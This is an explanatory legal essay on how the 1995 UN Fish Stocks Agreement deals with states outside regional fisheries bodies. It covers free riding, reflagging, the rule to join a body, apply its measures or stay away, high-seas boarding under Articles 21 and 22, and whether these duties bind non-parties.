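# Binding Non-Members and Free Riders under the UN Fish Stocks Agreement

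## How states outside a fishing agreement can defeat it

The 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement (the Agreement) is a treaty on managing fish stocks that move between national waters and the high seas, the waters beyond any state's jurisdiction. It builds on the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention), which sets out states' general rights and duties at sea. For many of these stocks, a regional fisheries management organization or arrangement (a regional body) adopts catch limits, closed seasons and other binding rules, known as conservation measures. Under the Agreement, a state whose vessels fish such a stock must join the regional body, apply its conservation measures without joining, or stop fishing the stock.

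The UN Fish Stocks Agreement responds to an older problem. When some states limit their catch, a state that has made no such commitment can send vessels to take the fish they leave. The success of the limits therefore depends partly on governments that never agreed to them.

### The freedom to fish and its conditions

A coastal state decides who may fish, and how much, in its exclusive economic zone, a belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles wide. On the high seas beyond it, no state has that power over other states' vessels. Vessels of any nationality may in principle fish there, and no central authority issues licences or closes a season.

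A fishing vessel flies the flag of the state that registers it, and on the high seas this flag State normally has sole jurisdiction over it. A Canadian patrol ship that meets a foreign trawler outside Canada's zone can photograph and report it, but ordinarily cannot arrest the crew or seize the catch without the flag State's consent or a treaty that gives consent in advance. When the members of a regional body agree on a quota, each member imposes it on the vessels under its own flag. No member can ordinarily impose the quota on a vessel whose flag State has stayed out of the agreement.

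Vessel owners can escape a regional body's quotas by changing flags. If a trawler under a member's flag has used up its quota by July, its owner can move it to the register of a non-member, a state that does not belong to the regional body, and keep fishing the same ground with the same crew and no quota. Some states register foreign-owned vessels for a fee and have little ability or desire to police them in distant waters. The Convention calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag State (Article 91), but it lets each state set its own conditions for registration. The Agreement's preamble lists "vessel reflagging to escape controls" among the problems of high seas fisheries, along with unregulated fishing and excessive fleet size (United Nations, 1995).

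The Convention places conditions on the freedom to fish. Article 87 lists fishing as a freedom of the high seas, subject to the Convention's conservation rules, and requires each state to exercise its freedoms with due regard for the interests of other states. Article 116 gives all states the right for their nationals to fish on the high seas, subject to their treaty obligations, the rights, duties and interests of coastal states, and the conservation articles that follow. Article 117 requires every state to take the measures for its own nationals that conservation requires, or to cooperate with other states in taking them. Article 118 requires states to cooperate in managing high seas resources. States whose nationals exploit the same resources, or different resources in the same area, must negotiate conservation measures and, "as appropriate", set up regional organizations.

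Article 119 requires states to base their measures on the best scientific evidence available. The measures must aim to keep or restore populations at levels that can produce the maximum sustainable yield (the largest catch a stock can support year after year), as qualified by environmental and economic factors. States must also exchange catch data, and their measures may not discriminate against the fishermen of any state.

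The right to fish on the high seas is qualified, and a state that refuses all cooperation breaches the Convention. But states that must negotiate need not reach agreement, and the articles set no quota, no deadline and no consequence for a state that keeps fishing through years of talks. Article 116 also makes the right to fish subject to a state's treaty obligations, so each new fisheries treaty narrows the right of the states that accept it and leaves the rights of other states unchanged. This is consistent with the third-state rule in the general law of treaties, under which a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent.

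### Which stocks, and which bodies

The problem is worst for stocks that cross the 200-mile line. The Agreement covers two types, straddling stocks and highly migratory stocks. A straddling stock occurs both within an exclusive economic zone and in the high seas next to it, and most of the stock may live on either side of the line. The Agreement does not define the term, but *United Nations Fish Stocks Agreement*, Swan's 2024 guide to the treaty, takes a working definition from Article 63 of the Convention and gives cod, halibut, pollock, jack mackerel and squid among the examples. Highly migratory stocks travel much further, often through the waters of several states. An annex to the Convention lists the species, which include tunas, marlins, swordfish and oceanic sharks. The annex also lists whales and dolphins, but the Agreement does not apply to them.

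A coastal State can run a strict fishery at home and still lose a straddling or highly migratory stock to vessels fishing just outside its zone. Coastal States also sometimes overfish stocks in their own zones that distant fleets have agreed to spare. Articles 63 and 64 of the Convention therefore require coastal and fishing states to work together on these stocks but, as Swan observes, the articles set up no framework or process for doing so.

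States usually manage the fish stocks covered by the Agreement through regional bodies. The UN Secretary-General counted nine key ones in 2006, according to Swan, and states have since set up three more. Some manage tuna and similar species across an ocean, such as the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission. Others manage mainly straddling and bottom-living stocks, such as the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization. The United Nations' *The UNFSA Toolkit* describes these bodies as open both to coastal States and to distant-water fishing nations, whose fleets work far from home.

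### The arithmetic of staying out

A hypothetical example shows why a state might prefer to stay outside an agreement even when it wants the stock to survive. Ten states share a stock. A state that restrains its fleet loses catch worth 3, and its restraint makes the stock healthier, which is worth 1 to each of the ten states, including itself.

If all ten states restrain their fishing, each receives 10, gives up 3 and ends up with 7. If one state leaves, it still receives 9 from the others' restraint and gives up nothing, so it ends up with 9. The remaining nine each receive 9, give up 3 and end up with 6. The state that leaves gains 2, the others together lose 9, and the total for the ten falls from 70 to 63.

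| States that restrain | Net result for each of them | Net result for each free rider |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | (none) |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | (none) | 0 |

A free rider is a state that benefits from other states' restraint without restraining its own fishing. The incentive to free ride does not weaken as the agreement shrinks. A state that restrains itself gives up 3 and gets back only 1, so it loses 2 whatever the other nine do. If every state therefore chooses not to restrain itself, each ends with 0, although each would have had 7 if all had restrained themselves. If fewer than three do so, they end up worse off than if none had.

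The example also suggests a remedy. A state has no reason to leave if doing so brings losses greater than 2, for instance because ports or buyers refuse its catch. Persuasion alone is less likely to work, since a free rider may fully accept that the stock needs protection and still do better by letting others protect it.

Real fisheries differ from these figures in several ways. States vary in size, and one with a large fleet may find it worthwhile to limit its catch even if it acts alone, because it receives so much of the benefit. States also meet every year, so members can respond to a departure by raising their own catch. That prospect may deter a state from leaving, but the response damages the stock if the state leaves anyway. Two other differences make the problem worse. Members can no longer catch the fish that an outsider takes, so the harm to them may be greater than a lost share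 of the benefit. The number of states is also not fixed at ten, because a vessel owner can reflag to an eleventh state that had no previous interest in the fishery.

A treaty limiting AI training would have the same problem, since a state outside it could train past the agreed limit and still benefit from any safety that other states' restraint produced.

### Why states negotiated the Agreement

Catches in the 1980s showed the weakness of the Convention's general duties. The high seas share of all marine catches rose from about 5 percent in the 1970s to more than 10 percent in the 1980s, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) cited by Swan. This was partly because coastal States extended their control to 200 miles under the Convention, which pushed fishing effort outward. Cod in the northwest Atlantic and pollock in the Bering Sea collapsed. Swan also points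 to weak enforcement by regional bodies and flag States, and to frequent disputes over allocation. Non-members were therefore only part of the problem, because members also overfished and failed to control their own vessels.

The 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro called for a separate conference on these stocks. That conference met in six sessions between 1993 and 1995 under Satya Nandan of Fiji. The hardest dispute was over the flag state's monopoly on enforcement. Coastal states argued that the Convention's enforcement provisions needed strengthening, while distant-water states held that international law did not permit another state to arrest and detain their vessels on the high seas. The conference settled on basic procedures for boarding and inspection that apply where a region has not adopted its own. Nandan said in 1995 that the terms on which new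 participants could enter a regional body had also been among the most debated subjects.

Delegates adopted the Agreement by consensus on 4 August 1995. It entered into force on 11 December 2001, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the official register. The United Nations toolkit gives the date as 21 December, which appears to be a mistake, because the Agreement was due to enter into force thirty days after the thirtieth ratification or accession, and Malta deposited the thirtieth on 11 November.

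### Who is inside and who is outside

The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* showed 95 parties to the Agreement in July 2026, most recently Sierra Leone. Verdragenbank's *Agreement for the implementation of the provisions of the United Nations Convention*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, also lists Albania, which acceded on 24 June 2026. That makes 96 parties, counting the European Union as well as its member states. The United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia and Norway are all parties.

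Of the Convention's 172 parties, 78 are non-parties to the Agreement, meaning that they have not accepted it. The United States and Iran have accepted the Agreement but not the Convention. Some of the 78 are landlocked and have almost no fishing fleet, so the count overstates the gap in the Agreement's coverage. It matters more that the non-parties include China, Argentina, Mexico, Peru, Malaysia and Türkiye.

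China is the most important state outside the Agreement, since by most estimates it has the largest distant-water fleet in the world. It signed the Agreement on 6 November 1996 but has not ratified it, according to Verdragenbank, so it is not a party. When it signed, it also made a declaration, listed by the United Nations, in which it interpreted narrowly the powers of foreign inspectors aboard its vessels. In 2025, however, China acceded to the FAO agreement on port State measures, which covers how a state treats foreign fishing vessels that ask to enter its ports, as World Fishing reported in *Quartet of new accessions to FAO fisheries treaties* (2025).

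Accepting the Agreement and joining a regional body are separate acts, so a state can do both, only one, or neither. The examples below all refer to the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, with membership as of 2025.

| Position | Example | Main source of its duties |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the Agreement, member of the regional body | Japan | The Agreement and the commission's conservation measures |
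| Party, but non-member | Panama | The Agreement, including its rule to join, apply the measures or stay away |
| Non-party, but member | China | The commission's founding treaty and conservation measures |
| Neither | Malaysia | The Convention's general duty to cooperate |

Panama is less of an outsider than the table suggests, because the commission has admitted it as a cooperating non-member, a state that agrees to apply a regional body's measures without joining. China is not a party to the Agreement, but in this region it has accepted many of the same duties through the commission's founding treaty, which borrows heavily from the Agreement. A non-party that belongs to the relevant regional body may in practice be less of a concern than a party that neither joins the body nor controls its own fleet.

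The UN Secretary-General's report *The status and implementation of the Agreement* (2003) gives some early support for this. In its survey, 22 of 28 states and regional bodies reported fully implementing the Agreement, including six of the eight non-parties. Few governments replied, and those that did assessed themselves, so the figures are better evidence of willingness to claim compliance than of compliance. The report also noted that no regional body then consisted only of parties to the Agreement. At least one now does, since every member of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission has accepted it.

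A state's position also varies from one ocean to another. Malaysia is not a party to the Agreement, but it is a member of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission. A state outside both the Agreement and the regional fisheries body does no harm until vessels under its flag begin to fish the stock. Once they do, the Convention still requires its parties to cooperate on conservation, even if they never accept the Agreement, as the United Nations report points out. Peru and Türkiye have accepted neither the Convention nor the Agreement, so any comparable duty has to come from other treaties they have joined or from customary law, the rules that bind states generally because states follow a practice and accept it as legally required.

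### Vessels without nationality and fishing entities

Some vessels fall outside the four positions because they have no flag State. A fishing vessel may have lost its registration or never had one. The Convention also allows other states to treat a ship as having no nationality if it sails under two or more flags and switches between them as convenient (Article 92). No flag State has exclusive jurisdiction over such a vessel, so any state's warship may board it under Article 110 to check its status. Article 21 of the Agreement contains a similar power for fishing vessels. The law is less settled on what a state may do after boarding. Some governments regard the absence of a flag as enough to let them seize the vessel and prosecute those aboard, while others look for a further link, such as the nationality of the master or owner.

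Taiwan is the opposite case. Its government has firm control over a very large distant-water fleet but lacks the international recognition it would need to become a party. Leaving that fleet out would have weakened the Agreement as much as any non-party's fleet does. Article 1 therefore extends the Agreement's terms, with the necessary changes, to "other fishing entities" whose vessels fish on the high seas, a phrase that avoids any ruling on statehood. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission takes the same approach. Taiwan participates as Chinese Taipei, after agreeing in a separate instrument to apply the commission's rules to its vessels.

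## What the Agreement requires of parties that stay outside a regional body

Several articles of the Agreement implement the rule that a party must join the regional body, apply its measures or not fish the stock. They specify who may fish, what a non-member's government must do about its own vessels, and when inspectors from member states may board those vessels on the high seas.

### Join, apply the measures or stay away

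Where a regional body has the competence to set conservation measures for a stock, Article 8(3) requires states that fish the stock on the high seas, and the relevant coastal states, to meet their duty to cooperate by joining the body or agreeing to apply its measures. A party can therefore no longer claim, as it could under the Convention alone, that negotiating indefinitely satisfies this duty. Article 8(3) also entitles states with a "real interest" in the fishery to join on terms that do not discriminate against them, though newcomers dispute whether regional bodies honour this.

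Under Article 8(4), only members of the regional body, and states that agree to apply its measures, "shall have access to the fishery resources to which those measures apply". A party that neither joins nor agrees to apply the measures has given up, in its relations with the other parties, the right to fish the stock.

A state that neither joins the regional body nor agrees to apply its measures loses access to the stock, and Article 17 sets out its government's duties. Under Article 17(1), it must still cooperate in conserving the stock. Under Article 17(2), it must not authorize its vessels to fish the stock. Issuing such a licence breaches the Agreement, even without proof that the stock was harmed.

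Articles 8(4) and 17(2) leave a gap because they cover only stocks for which the regional body has adopted measures. If a body has authority over a squid stock but has never set a rule for it, a non-member can license vessels to catch the squid without breaching Article 17(2). The duty in Article 8(3) is wider because it applies wherever a body has the competence to set measures, whether or not it has set any. Where no competent body exists, Article 8(5) requires coastal and fishing states to create one or make some other arrangement.

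The Agreement also does not explain how a state "agrees to apply" measures. Under its wording, a letter promising to respect them might be enough. Cooperating non-member status, which Panama holds in the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), gives such a promise a recognized form and lets the regional body decide whose promise to accept.

### What the flag State must do about its vessels

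Article 17(2) forbids a government to authorize fishing, but a vessel can also fish without authorization. Article 18 therefore requires each flag State to control its high seas fishing vessels through licences or permits, and to prohibit high seas fishing without one. Vessels must carry the licence and show it to authorized inspectors. The flag State must also keep a record of the vessels it has licensed, require them to report their position and catch, and check those reports through measures such as observers, inspections and landing records.

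Under Article 18(2), a state may license a vessel to fish on the high seas only if it can effectively exercise its responsibilities over that vessel, which is a stricter requirement than the Convention's "genuine link". A registry that sells its flag to foreign owners and cannot track their ships therefore cannot lawfully license those ships to fish any high seas stock.

Articles 18(1) and 19(1) require a flag State to ensure that its vessels comply with regional conservation measures, with no exception for non-members. When another State alleges a violation, the flag State must investigate immediately and fully, report on progress, and start proceedings if the evidence is sufficient. Penalties must be severe enough to discourage violations and must deprive offenders of their gains. A fine of $20,000 on an illegal catch worth $500,000 would not meet this standard. After a serious violation,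 the vessel may not fish on the high seas until its owner has complied with the penalties.

All of this still depends on the flag State's own willingness to act, which is often what is missing.

### The separate treatment of fishing entities

Under Article 17(3), members of a regional body must ask fishing entities such as Taiwan to cooperate fully, so that their vessels follow the conservation measures in practice, whatever the entities' legal status. In return, these entities receive benefits from the fishery in proportion to their commitment to comply, an arrangement that Article 17(2) does not extend to non-member states.

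The Agreement's boarding rules are harder to apply to fishing entities. Article 1(3) extends the Agreement to these entities, but Article 21 permits inspectors to board vessels of "another State Party", and a fishing entity cannot be a State Party. Chen (2014), in *Fishing Entity Enforcement in High Seas Fisheries*, finds that the differences between entities and states leave ambiguities in regional bodies, especially over enforcement.

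The Pacific commission, WCPFC, avoided the question with paired notices. Under its procedures, the boarding rules apply between a contracting party and a fishing entity once the contracting party notifies the commission. New Zealand gave notice on 1 August 2008 and Chinese Taipei replied on 23 October, according to WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection*. The Cook Islands, the United States, Japan, France and Australia followed by the end of 2010, and Canada in 2023. Inspectors have since boarded Chinese Taipei's vessels more often than any other fleet's in the region. Those vessels account for 653 of the 1,510 boardings since 2008, according to WCPFC's *Annual Report on High Seas Boarding and Inspections (HSBI) Scheme* (2026). Chinese Taipei also has 20 inspection vessels on the commission's register and has carried out three boardings.

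### A boarding from start to finish

An invented case shows how Articles 21 and 22 work. The trawler *Corvina* flies the flag of Meridia, a party to the Agreement. Meridia has neither joined the regional body that manages jack mackerel in the area nor agreed to apply its measures. The body has divided a quota among its members but has no boarding procedures of its own. A patrol ship from Ostland finds the *Corvina* on the high seas with the trawler's net in the water.

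Ostland may board the *Corvina* because Ostland is both a party to the Agreement and a member of the regional body, and Meridia is a party to the Agreement. It does not matter that Meridia is not a member of the regional body. If Ostland were a party but not a member, it would have no right to board under Article 21(1).

The inspectors need no prior suspicion, since the article allows boarding to ensure compliance. Before any boarding, Ostland must tell the states whose vessels fish in the region what identification its inspectors carry. Its patrol ship must also be clearly marked as a government vessel.

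Once aboard, the inspectors show the master their credentials and a copy of the jack mackerel measures. They begin notifying Meridia at the same time, and they may not stop the master from contacting the Meridian authorities. They can examine the licence, gear, equipment, records, facilities and fish. They must interfere as little as possible with the fishing, protect the quality of the catch where practicable, and avoid harassment. The master receives a copy of their report, which must include any objection he wants to record.

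The inspectors must leave promptly if they find no evidence of a serious violation. Suppose instead they find 200 tonnes of jack mackerel in the hold, but the logbook records only 40. They then have "clear grounds for believing" that the vessel has broken the conservation measures. Ostland secures the evidence and promptly notifies Meridia of the alleged violation.

The Agreement does not define "clear grounds", but the phrase suggests more than a hunch and less than proof. In a case like this one, the test governs what the inspectors may do after boarding. It becomes a condition for boarding under Article 21(14), which covers a vessel that breaks the measures on the high seas and then enters the inspecting state's waters on the same trip.

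What Ostland can do next depends on whether the violation is serious. Article 21(11) lists the following as serious violations:

- fishing without a valid licence from the flag State
- failing to keep accurate catch records, or seriously misreporting the catch, contrary to the regional body's rules
- fishing in a closed area or season, without a quota, or after using up a quota
- deliberately fishing a stock that is under a moratorium or a ban
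- using prohibited gear
- falsifying or hiding the vessel's markings, identity or registration
- hiding, tampering with or disposing of evidence
- committing several violations that together show serious disregard for the measures
- any other violation that the regional body's procedures specify.

The false logbook probably qualifies. So does the fishing itself, because the regional body has given Meridia no quota. This list puts non-members' vessels at particular risk, since almost any fishing by a complete outsider for a stock under quota could count as a serious violation. A Meridian licence for jack mackerel would not help the *Corvina* much, since Meridia would have broken Article 17(2) by issuing it.

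Meridia has three working days from receipt of the notification to respond. It can either investigate the case itself and, if the evidence justifies it, take enforcement action, or authorize Ostland to investigate. If Ostland's investigation confirms the violation, Meridia must either act against the vessel or authorize Ostland to take the enforcement steps Meridia specifies.

If Meridia fails to respond or to take the action that Article 21 requires, the inspectors may stay on board and continue to secure evidence. They may also require the master to help with further investigation, including by bringing the *Corvina* without delay to the nearest appropriate port. Ostland must immediately tell Meridia which port it has chosen. The text is less clear about whether the inspectors may stay on board during the three days Meridia has to respond. It requires them to leave promptly only if they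 find no evidence of a serious violation, which implies that they may otherwise stay.

Meridia can take the case back even after its deadline has passed. Under Article 21(12), if Meridia asks for the vessel, Ostland must release it and hand over full information about its investigation. Article 21 does not let Ostland fine the owner or try the master for breaking the regional measures unless Meridia authorizes it. Meridia could use this power in bad faith by recovering the vessel and then letting the case lapse. That would breach its duties under Article 19, but Ostland could then only complain against Meridia and would no longer control the *Corvina*.

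If the master refuses to let inspectors aboard, Meridia, as the flag State, must order him to accept the boarding immediately, unless safety at sea requires a delay. If he still refuses, Meridia must suspend the vessel's authorization to fish and order it back to port. Inspectors may use force only as far as necessary for their own safety and where someone obstructs them in their duties, and never beyond what the circumstances reasonably require. Some regional bodies add their own sanction. WCPFC's *HSBI event cancelled or boarding refused*, a guide for inspecting authorities, classifies a master's refusal as a violation in itself.

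### Default rules, the alternative mechanism and liability

Regional bodies had until August 1997, two years after the Agreement was adopted, to establish boarding procedures consistent with Articles 21 and 22. Where a body has none, the procedures in those articles apply until it adopts some. The deadline passed more than four years before the Agreement entered into force, so parties could use the default procedures as soon as it took effect.

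*High Seas Boarding and Inspection Schemes* (2025), an advocacy brief for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, describes the default as a last resort, to be used after all efforts to establish a regional scheme have failed. Article 21(3) contains no such condition. A state may still have good diplomatic reasons to wait, because a unilateral boarding could make a common scheme harder to negotiate.

A regional body may set a different period for the flag State's response, name the ports to which inspectors may take a vessel, and add to the list of serious violations. Its procedures may not discriminate against non-members.

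Article 21(15) allows members to limit boarding among themselves if their regional body has another mechanism that effectively ensures compliance with its measures. The Agreement gives no example of such a mechanism. A body whose members' vessels all carry independent observers might argue that it qualifies, though it would have to show that the observers' reports led flag States to act. The exception applies only between members, so it does not protect a non-member party's vessels from boarding.

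Under Article 21(18), an inspecting state is liable for loss caused by action that was unlawful or went beyond what was reasonably required "in the light of available information". If Ostland took the *Corvina* to port after misreading its catch records, and the fish spoiled, Ostland's liability would depend on what the inspectors could reasonably have concluded at the time. A later finding that the vessel was innocent would not be enough to make Ostland liable. Enforcement must also be proportionate to the violation, so a minor error in a logbook would not justify days of delay.

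### Where boarding schemes operate

*High Seas Boarding and Inspection Schemes* reports that seven regional bodies have boarding schemes. The years below come from the brief and do not always mark the first inspections at sea. The North-East Atlantic body, for example, was inspecting vessels well before 2019.

| Regional body | Year | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources | 1987 | System of inspection under its founding convention |
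| Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization | 1998 | Joint international inspection scheme |
| Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission | 2006 | Amended in 2025 |
| North Pacific Fisheries Commission | 2017 | Latest version from 2024 |
| Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement | 2019 | Latest version listed from 2021 |
| North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission | 2019 | Part of a wider control scheme |
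| South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation | 2023 | Previously relied on Articles 21 and 22 |

The Agreement's default rules can serve as a working scheme. The South Pacific body's boarding measure explicitly relied on the Agreement's articles until the body adopted its own procedures in 2023.

Boarding schemes provide weaker coverage for tuna outside the western Pacific. ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, adopted a scheme in 1975 and applied it to eastern bluefin tuna in 2006, but the United States later told the other members that the text did not match modern practice. The EU IUU Fishing Coalition, a group of campaign organizations, called for a scheme in the eastern Pacific in a statement for the 103rd meeting of the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission.

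The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission had no boarding scheme when its members received the 2025 brief. Some members doubted that its founding agreement, which predates the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, gave it authority to create one. The FAO's Legal Office advised in May 2022 that the commission could adopt boarding measures, and that members that are parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement are obliged to establish them. In the meantime, a party that belongs to the commission may use the Agreement's default procedures to board another party's vessel, but not a vessel from Malaysia, which is a commission member but not a party to the Agreement.

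The western Pacific scheme has the most detailed public record. WCPFC reports 134 boardings in 2025, compared with 169 in 2018 and 36 in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections. Seventeen members, with 239 active inspection vessels between them, have given notice that they intend to take part, but two of them, the United States and France, have carried out about three quarters of all boardings since 2008. Many states lack ships that can patrol so far from home, and the 2025 brief recommends that they place their inspectors on other members' vessels.

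A vessel's chance of being boarded by inspectors varies greatly with its flag. In 2024, inspectors boarded 33 of the 358 Chinese vessels that fished in the area, but only one of Japan's 381. China is not a party to the Agreement, but inspectors may board its vessels there because it accepted the commission's own treaty and procedures.

Inspectors reported at least one infringement in 43 percent of boardings between 2008 and 2026, and a serious one in 9 percent. These figures do not measure compliance across the fleet. Australian inspectors noted infringements in 77 percent of their boardings and American inspectors in 31 percent, a gap that may reflect how they choose vessels and how closely they inspect them. The reports also contain allegations, which the flag State still has to investigate. This can take years, even when the flag State first responds within days. Of the infringements alleged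 from 2021 to 2025, 59 were still under investigation and another 39 were listed as new cases.

### Whether the schemes reach non-members

Article 21(1) covers the vessels of parties that have not joined the regional body, but regional schemes tend to be written for members. Under WCPFC's procedures, each member must ensure that vessels flying its flag accept boarding. WCPFC's *CMM 2006-08 07*, which records that obligation, extends it to all "CCMs" (members, cooperating non-members and participating territories) with vessels on the commission's register. In the North Pacific, NPFC's procedures define the authorities of the fishing vessel as those of a member of the commission.

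For a complete outsider such as Meridia, the power to board would therefore come from the Agreement itself, but it is unclear which procedures would apply. The default rules operate where a regional body has not established boarding procedures, and a body with a scheme for its own members has established some. Inspectors could argue that the default still applies to non-members, because Article 21 requires procedures that cover them. The flag State could reply that the body has replaced the default with a scheme that does not mention outsiders. The inspectors' reading fits Article 21(1) better, because the flag State's would let a regional body remove a power that the Agreement expressly grants.

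A WCPFC report lists nine boardings of vessels from Panama, one of which led to a reported infringement, but Panama is a cooperating non-member. It also lists single boardings of vessels from Belize, Ecuador, El Salvador, Liberia and Singapore, without giving those states' status in the commission at the time. None of these can be identified as a boarding of a complete outsider's vessel under Article 21 alone.

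Governments may have had little need for such boardings, for instance because outsiders accepted cooperating status or stayed away. They may also have wanted to avoid a diplomatic dispute over an untested power. The boarding figures do not show which of these reasons applied.

### Consent given in advance

If Ostland's inspectors board the *Corvina*, they enforce a quota that Meridia did not vote for and may have opposed. This appears to conflict with the third-state rule, because Meridia never accepted the treaty that created the regional body. The usual answer is that Meridia consented by becoming a party to the Agreement, which requires it to respect regional measures or keep its vessels away from the stock, and lets other parties' inspectors check that it does.

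Franckx argues in *Pacta Tertiis and the Agreement for the Implementation* (2000) that states may relax exclusive flag State jurisdiction among themselves, since no peremptory norm (a rule from which no treaty can depart) prevents it. States had often done this before 1995. An 1884 convention made exceptions to protect submarine cables, Canada and the United States made one for halibut in 1953, and Britain agreed in 1981 to let American authorities stop British vessels suspected of smuggling drugs. The Agreement was new in applying the same technique to fisheries in a treaty that any state could join.

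The negotiating record supports him. Norway, one of the most active coastal States at the conference, said in April 1995 that enforcement would take place between the parties "on the basis of consent", whether or not they belonged to the regional body. It therefore saw no departure from international law.

José de Yturriaga objected that the boarding articles seem to ignore the third-state rule. Laurent Lucchini and Michel Voelckel objected that vessels from states outside a regional body do not escape its measures. Franckx replies that Lucchini and Voelckel confuse two groups of outside states. Some, like Meridia, have accepted the Agreement, which authorizes the boarding. Others have not accepted it, and he maintains that Article 21 gives no power to board their vessels.

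This answer is convincing for the power to board, because Meridia could read the terms of that power before it ratified. It is less convincing for the content of the measures, because a government that became a party in 2001 consented to quotas that other states would set decades later, for stocks that perhaps nobody was fishing at the time. Franckx points out that the Convention already relies on this kind of consent where it refers to "generally accepted international rules and standards", which other bodies continue to develop after a state has joined.

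The Agreement also limits what a non-member has accepted. Article 1 defines conservation measures as those that states adopt and apply consistently with international law, as reflected in the Convention and the Agreement. A non-member could challenge a quota that had no scientific basis or that a regional body applied in a discriminatory way. Meridia can also avoid the measures by keeping its vessels from fishing the stock, or it can join the regional body and gain a vote.

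A party that stays outside a regional body cannot accept the rest of the Agreement and refuse boarding, because Article 42 prohibits reservations. Article 43 permits only declarations that do not exclude or modify the text's legal effect. Franckx therefore advises governments that have difficulty with these duties to consider not becoming parties. China signed with a declaration on inspectors' powers and never ratified. This is consistent with Franckx's advice but does not prove that boarding was the reason. Requiring parties to consent to boarding in advance makes enforcement possible against non-members of regional bodies, but it also gives reluctant fishing states a reason to stay outside the Agreement.

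## Whether the duties bind states that never joined the Agreement

A party such as Meridia accepted the duties in Articles 8, 17 and 21 when it joined the Agreement. Many fishing states have never joined. Suppose Calder, another invented state, is a party to the Convention but not to the Agreement, and belongs to no regional body. It licenses six trawlers to catch jack mackerel on the grounds where Ostland's inspectors met the *Corvina*. The regional body has divided the whole quota among its members, and Calder ignores the allocation.

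Ostland can ask Calder to withdraw the trawlers, but lawyers disagree about whether it can also accuse Calder of breaking the law. If the fishing is unlawful, Ostland can claim compensation and demand that the fishing stop. It may also be able to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise breach its own obligations to Calder. If the fishing is lawful, Ostland can apply only pressure that doesn't breach those obligations.

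### The argument that the duties reach every fishing state

Articles 8(3), 8(4) and 17 apply to "States", while Article 21 lets inspectors board only the vessels of "another State Party". Article 1 defines States Parties as states that have consented to be bound and for which the Agreement is in force. The negotiators used this narrower term for boarding but the wider one for the rules on access, which suggests that they meant the access rules to apply to every state that fishes, including Calder.

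A firmer argument starts from the Convention, which Calder has accepted. Articles 117 and 118 require Calder to cooperate with the other states that fish the stock, but do not specify what cooperation involves. On this view, Article 8 of the Agreement supplies that detail. Once a competent regional body exists, a state can join it, follow its rules or leave the stock alone, and a state that does none of these is hard to describe as cooperating. Calder would then be in breach of the Convention, whether or not it had accepted the Agreement.

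The Agreement's full title supports this reading, since it describes a treaty "for the Implementation" of the Convention's provisions. The UN General Assembly had also instructed the conference to produce results fully consistent with the Convention. Franckx quotes Lawrence Juda, who explained in 1997 why calling the Agreement an implementation might matter. If the rule against fishing implements the Convention, it arguably declares law that already binds all the Convention's parties, but if it develops the law further, it binds only the states that accept the Agreement, and free riding may return.

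In a 1999 book, the Chilean international lawyer Francisco Orrego Vicuña gave some support to the first possibility. He argued that even the Agreement's new provisions only carry out a principle of effective conservation and management that the Convention already contains.

States that have accepted neither treaty, such as Peru and Türkiye, also have some duties towards other fishing states. In the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case of 1974, between the United Kingdom and Iceland, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that states must have due regard for each other's rights and for the needs of conservation. The Convention did not yet exist, so the Court was applying customary law. If Article 8 spells out what this customary duty requires, its requirements could in principle bind every fishing state.

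In a 1998 article on Atlantic tuna, Elizabeth deLone read Article 8(4) as barring non-parties from fishing in a regional body's area, and concluded that it "effectively puts an end to the inefficient and harmful free-rider problem". Jost Delbrück argued that the Agreement creates obligations *erga omnes*, which states owe to the international community as a whole. Franckx reports both claims, but rejects deLone's reading and calls Delbrück's perspective the more radical one.

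Others have asked whether the rules of regional bodies could become objective regimes, which are arrangements for a particular area that other states must respect even though they never accepted the treaty behind them. The demilitarization of the Åland Islands in the Baltic is a common example. A regional body's quota might qualify if the states most concerned with a stock set it on behalf of everyone with an interest in the sea. However, the concept has an uncertain place in the law. The UN's International Law Commission considered an article on objective regimes when it drafted the modern law of treaties in the 1960s, but left it out. Rosemary Rayfuse subtitled her 1999 article on the Agreement as an objective regime "A Case of Wishful Thinking?"

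Rengifo Lozano (2001), in *International Regime for Fisheries on the High Seas*, instead treats the Agreement as part of a wider regime of principles, organizations and procedures that is already reshaping the freedom to fish. This may accurately describe how states behave, but such a regime can influence a government without legally binding it, so the argument does not show that Calder has broken the law.

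Much of this writing reflects impatience with the requirement of consent. Dinah Shelton, whom Franckx also cites, warned that the fish will have disappeared if states wait for unanimity. Her warning is a good reason to want a rule that binds all states, but it does not prove that one exists.

### What courts have required of flag States

International courts have not decided a case like Calder's, but they have derived demanding duties for flag States from the Convention alone. This supports the argument that States outside the Agreement already have obligations.

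In 2013 a West African fisheries commission asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) for an advisory opinion. According to Stephens (2015), in *ITLOS Advisory Opinion*, unlawful foreign fishing was undermining the seven member states' control of their stocks, most of which were fully exploited or overexploited. The commission's first question was what obligations a flag State has when its vessels carry out illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing in another state's exclusive economic zone (ITLOS, 2015).

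The Tribunal replied that the flag State must exercise due diligence to prevent such fishing. This duty of conduct requires a government to make its best efforts but not to guarantee that no vessel will offend. The passage Chatham House quotes from the opinion expressly covers a flag State that is not a party to the West African states' treaty on access to their fisheries, so a distant fishing nation could not escape the duty by refusing to accept that treaty.

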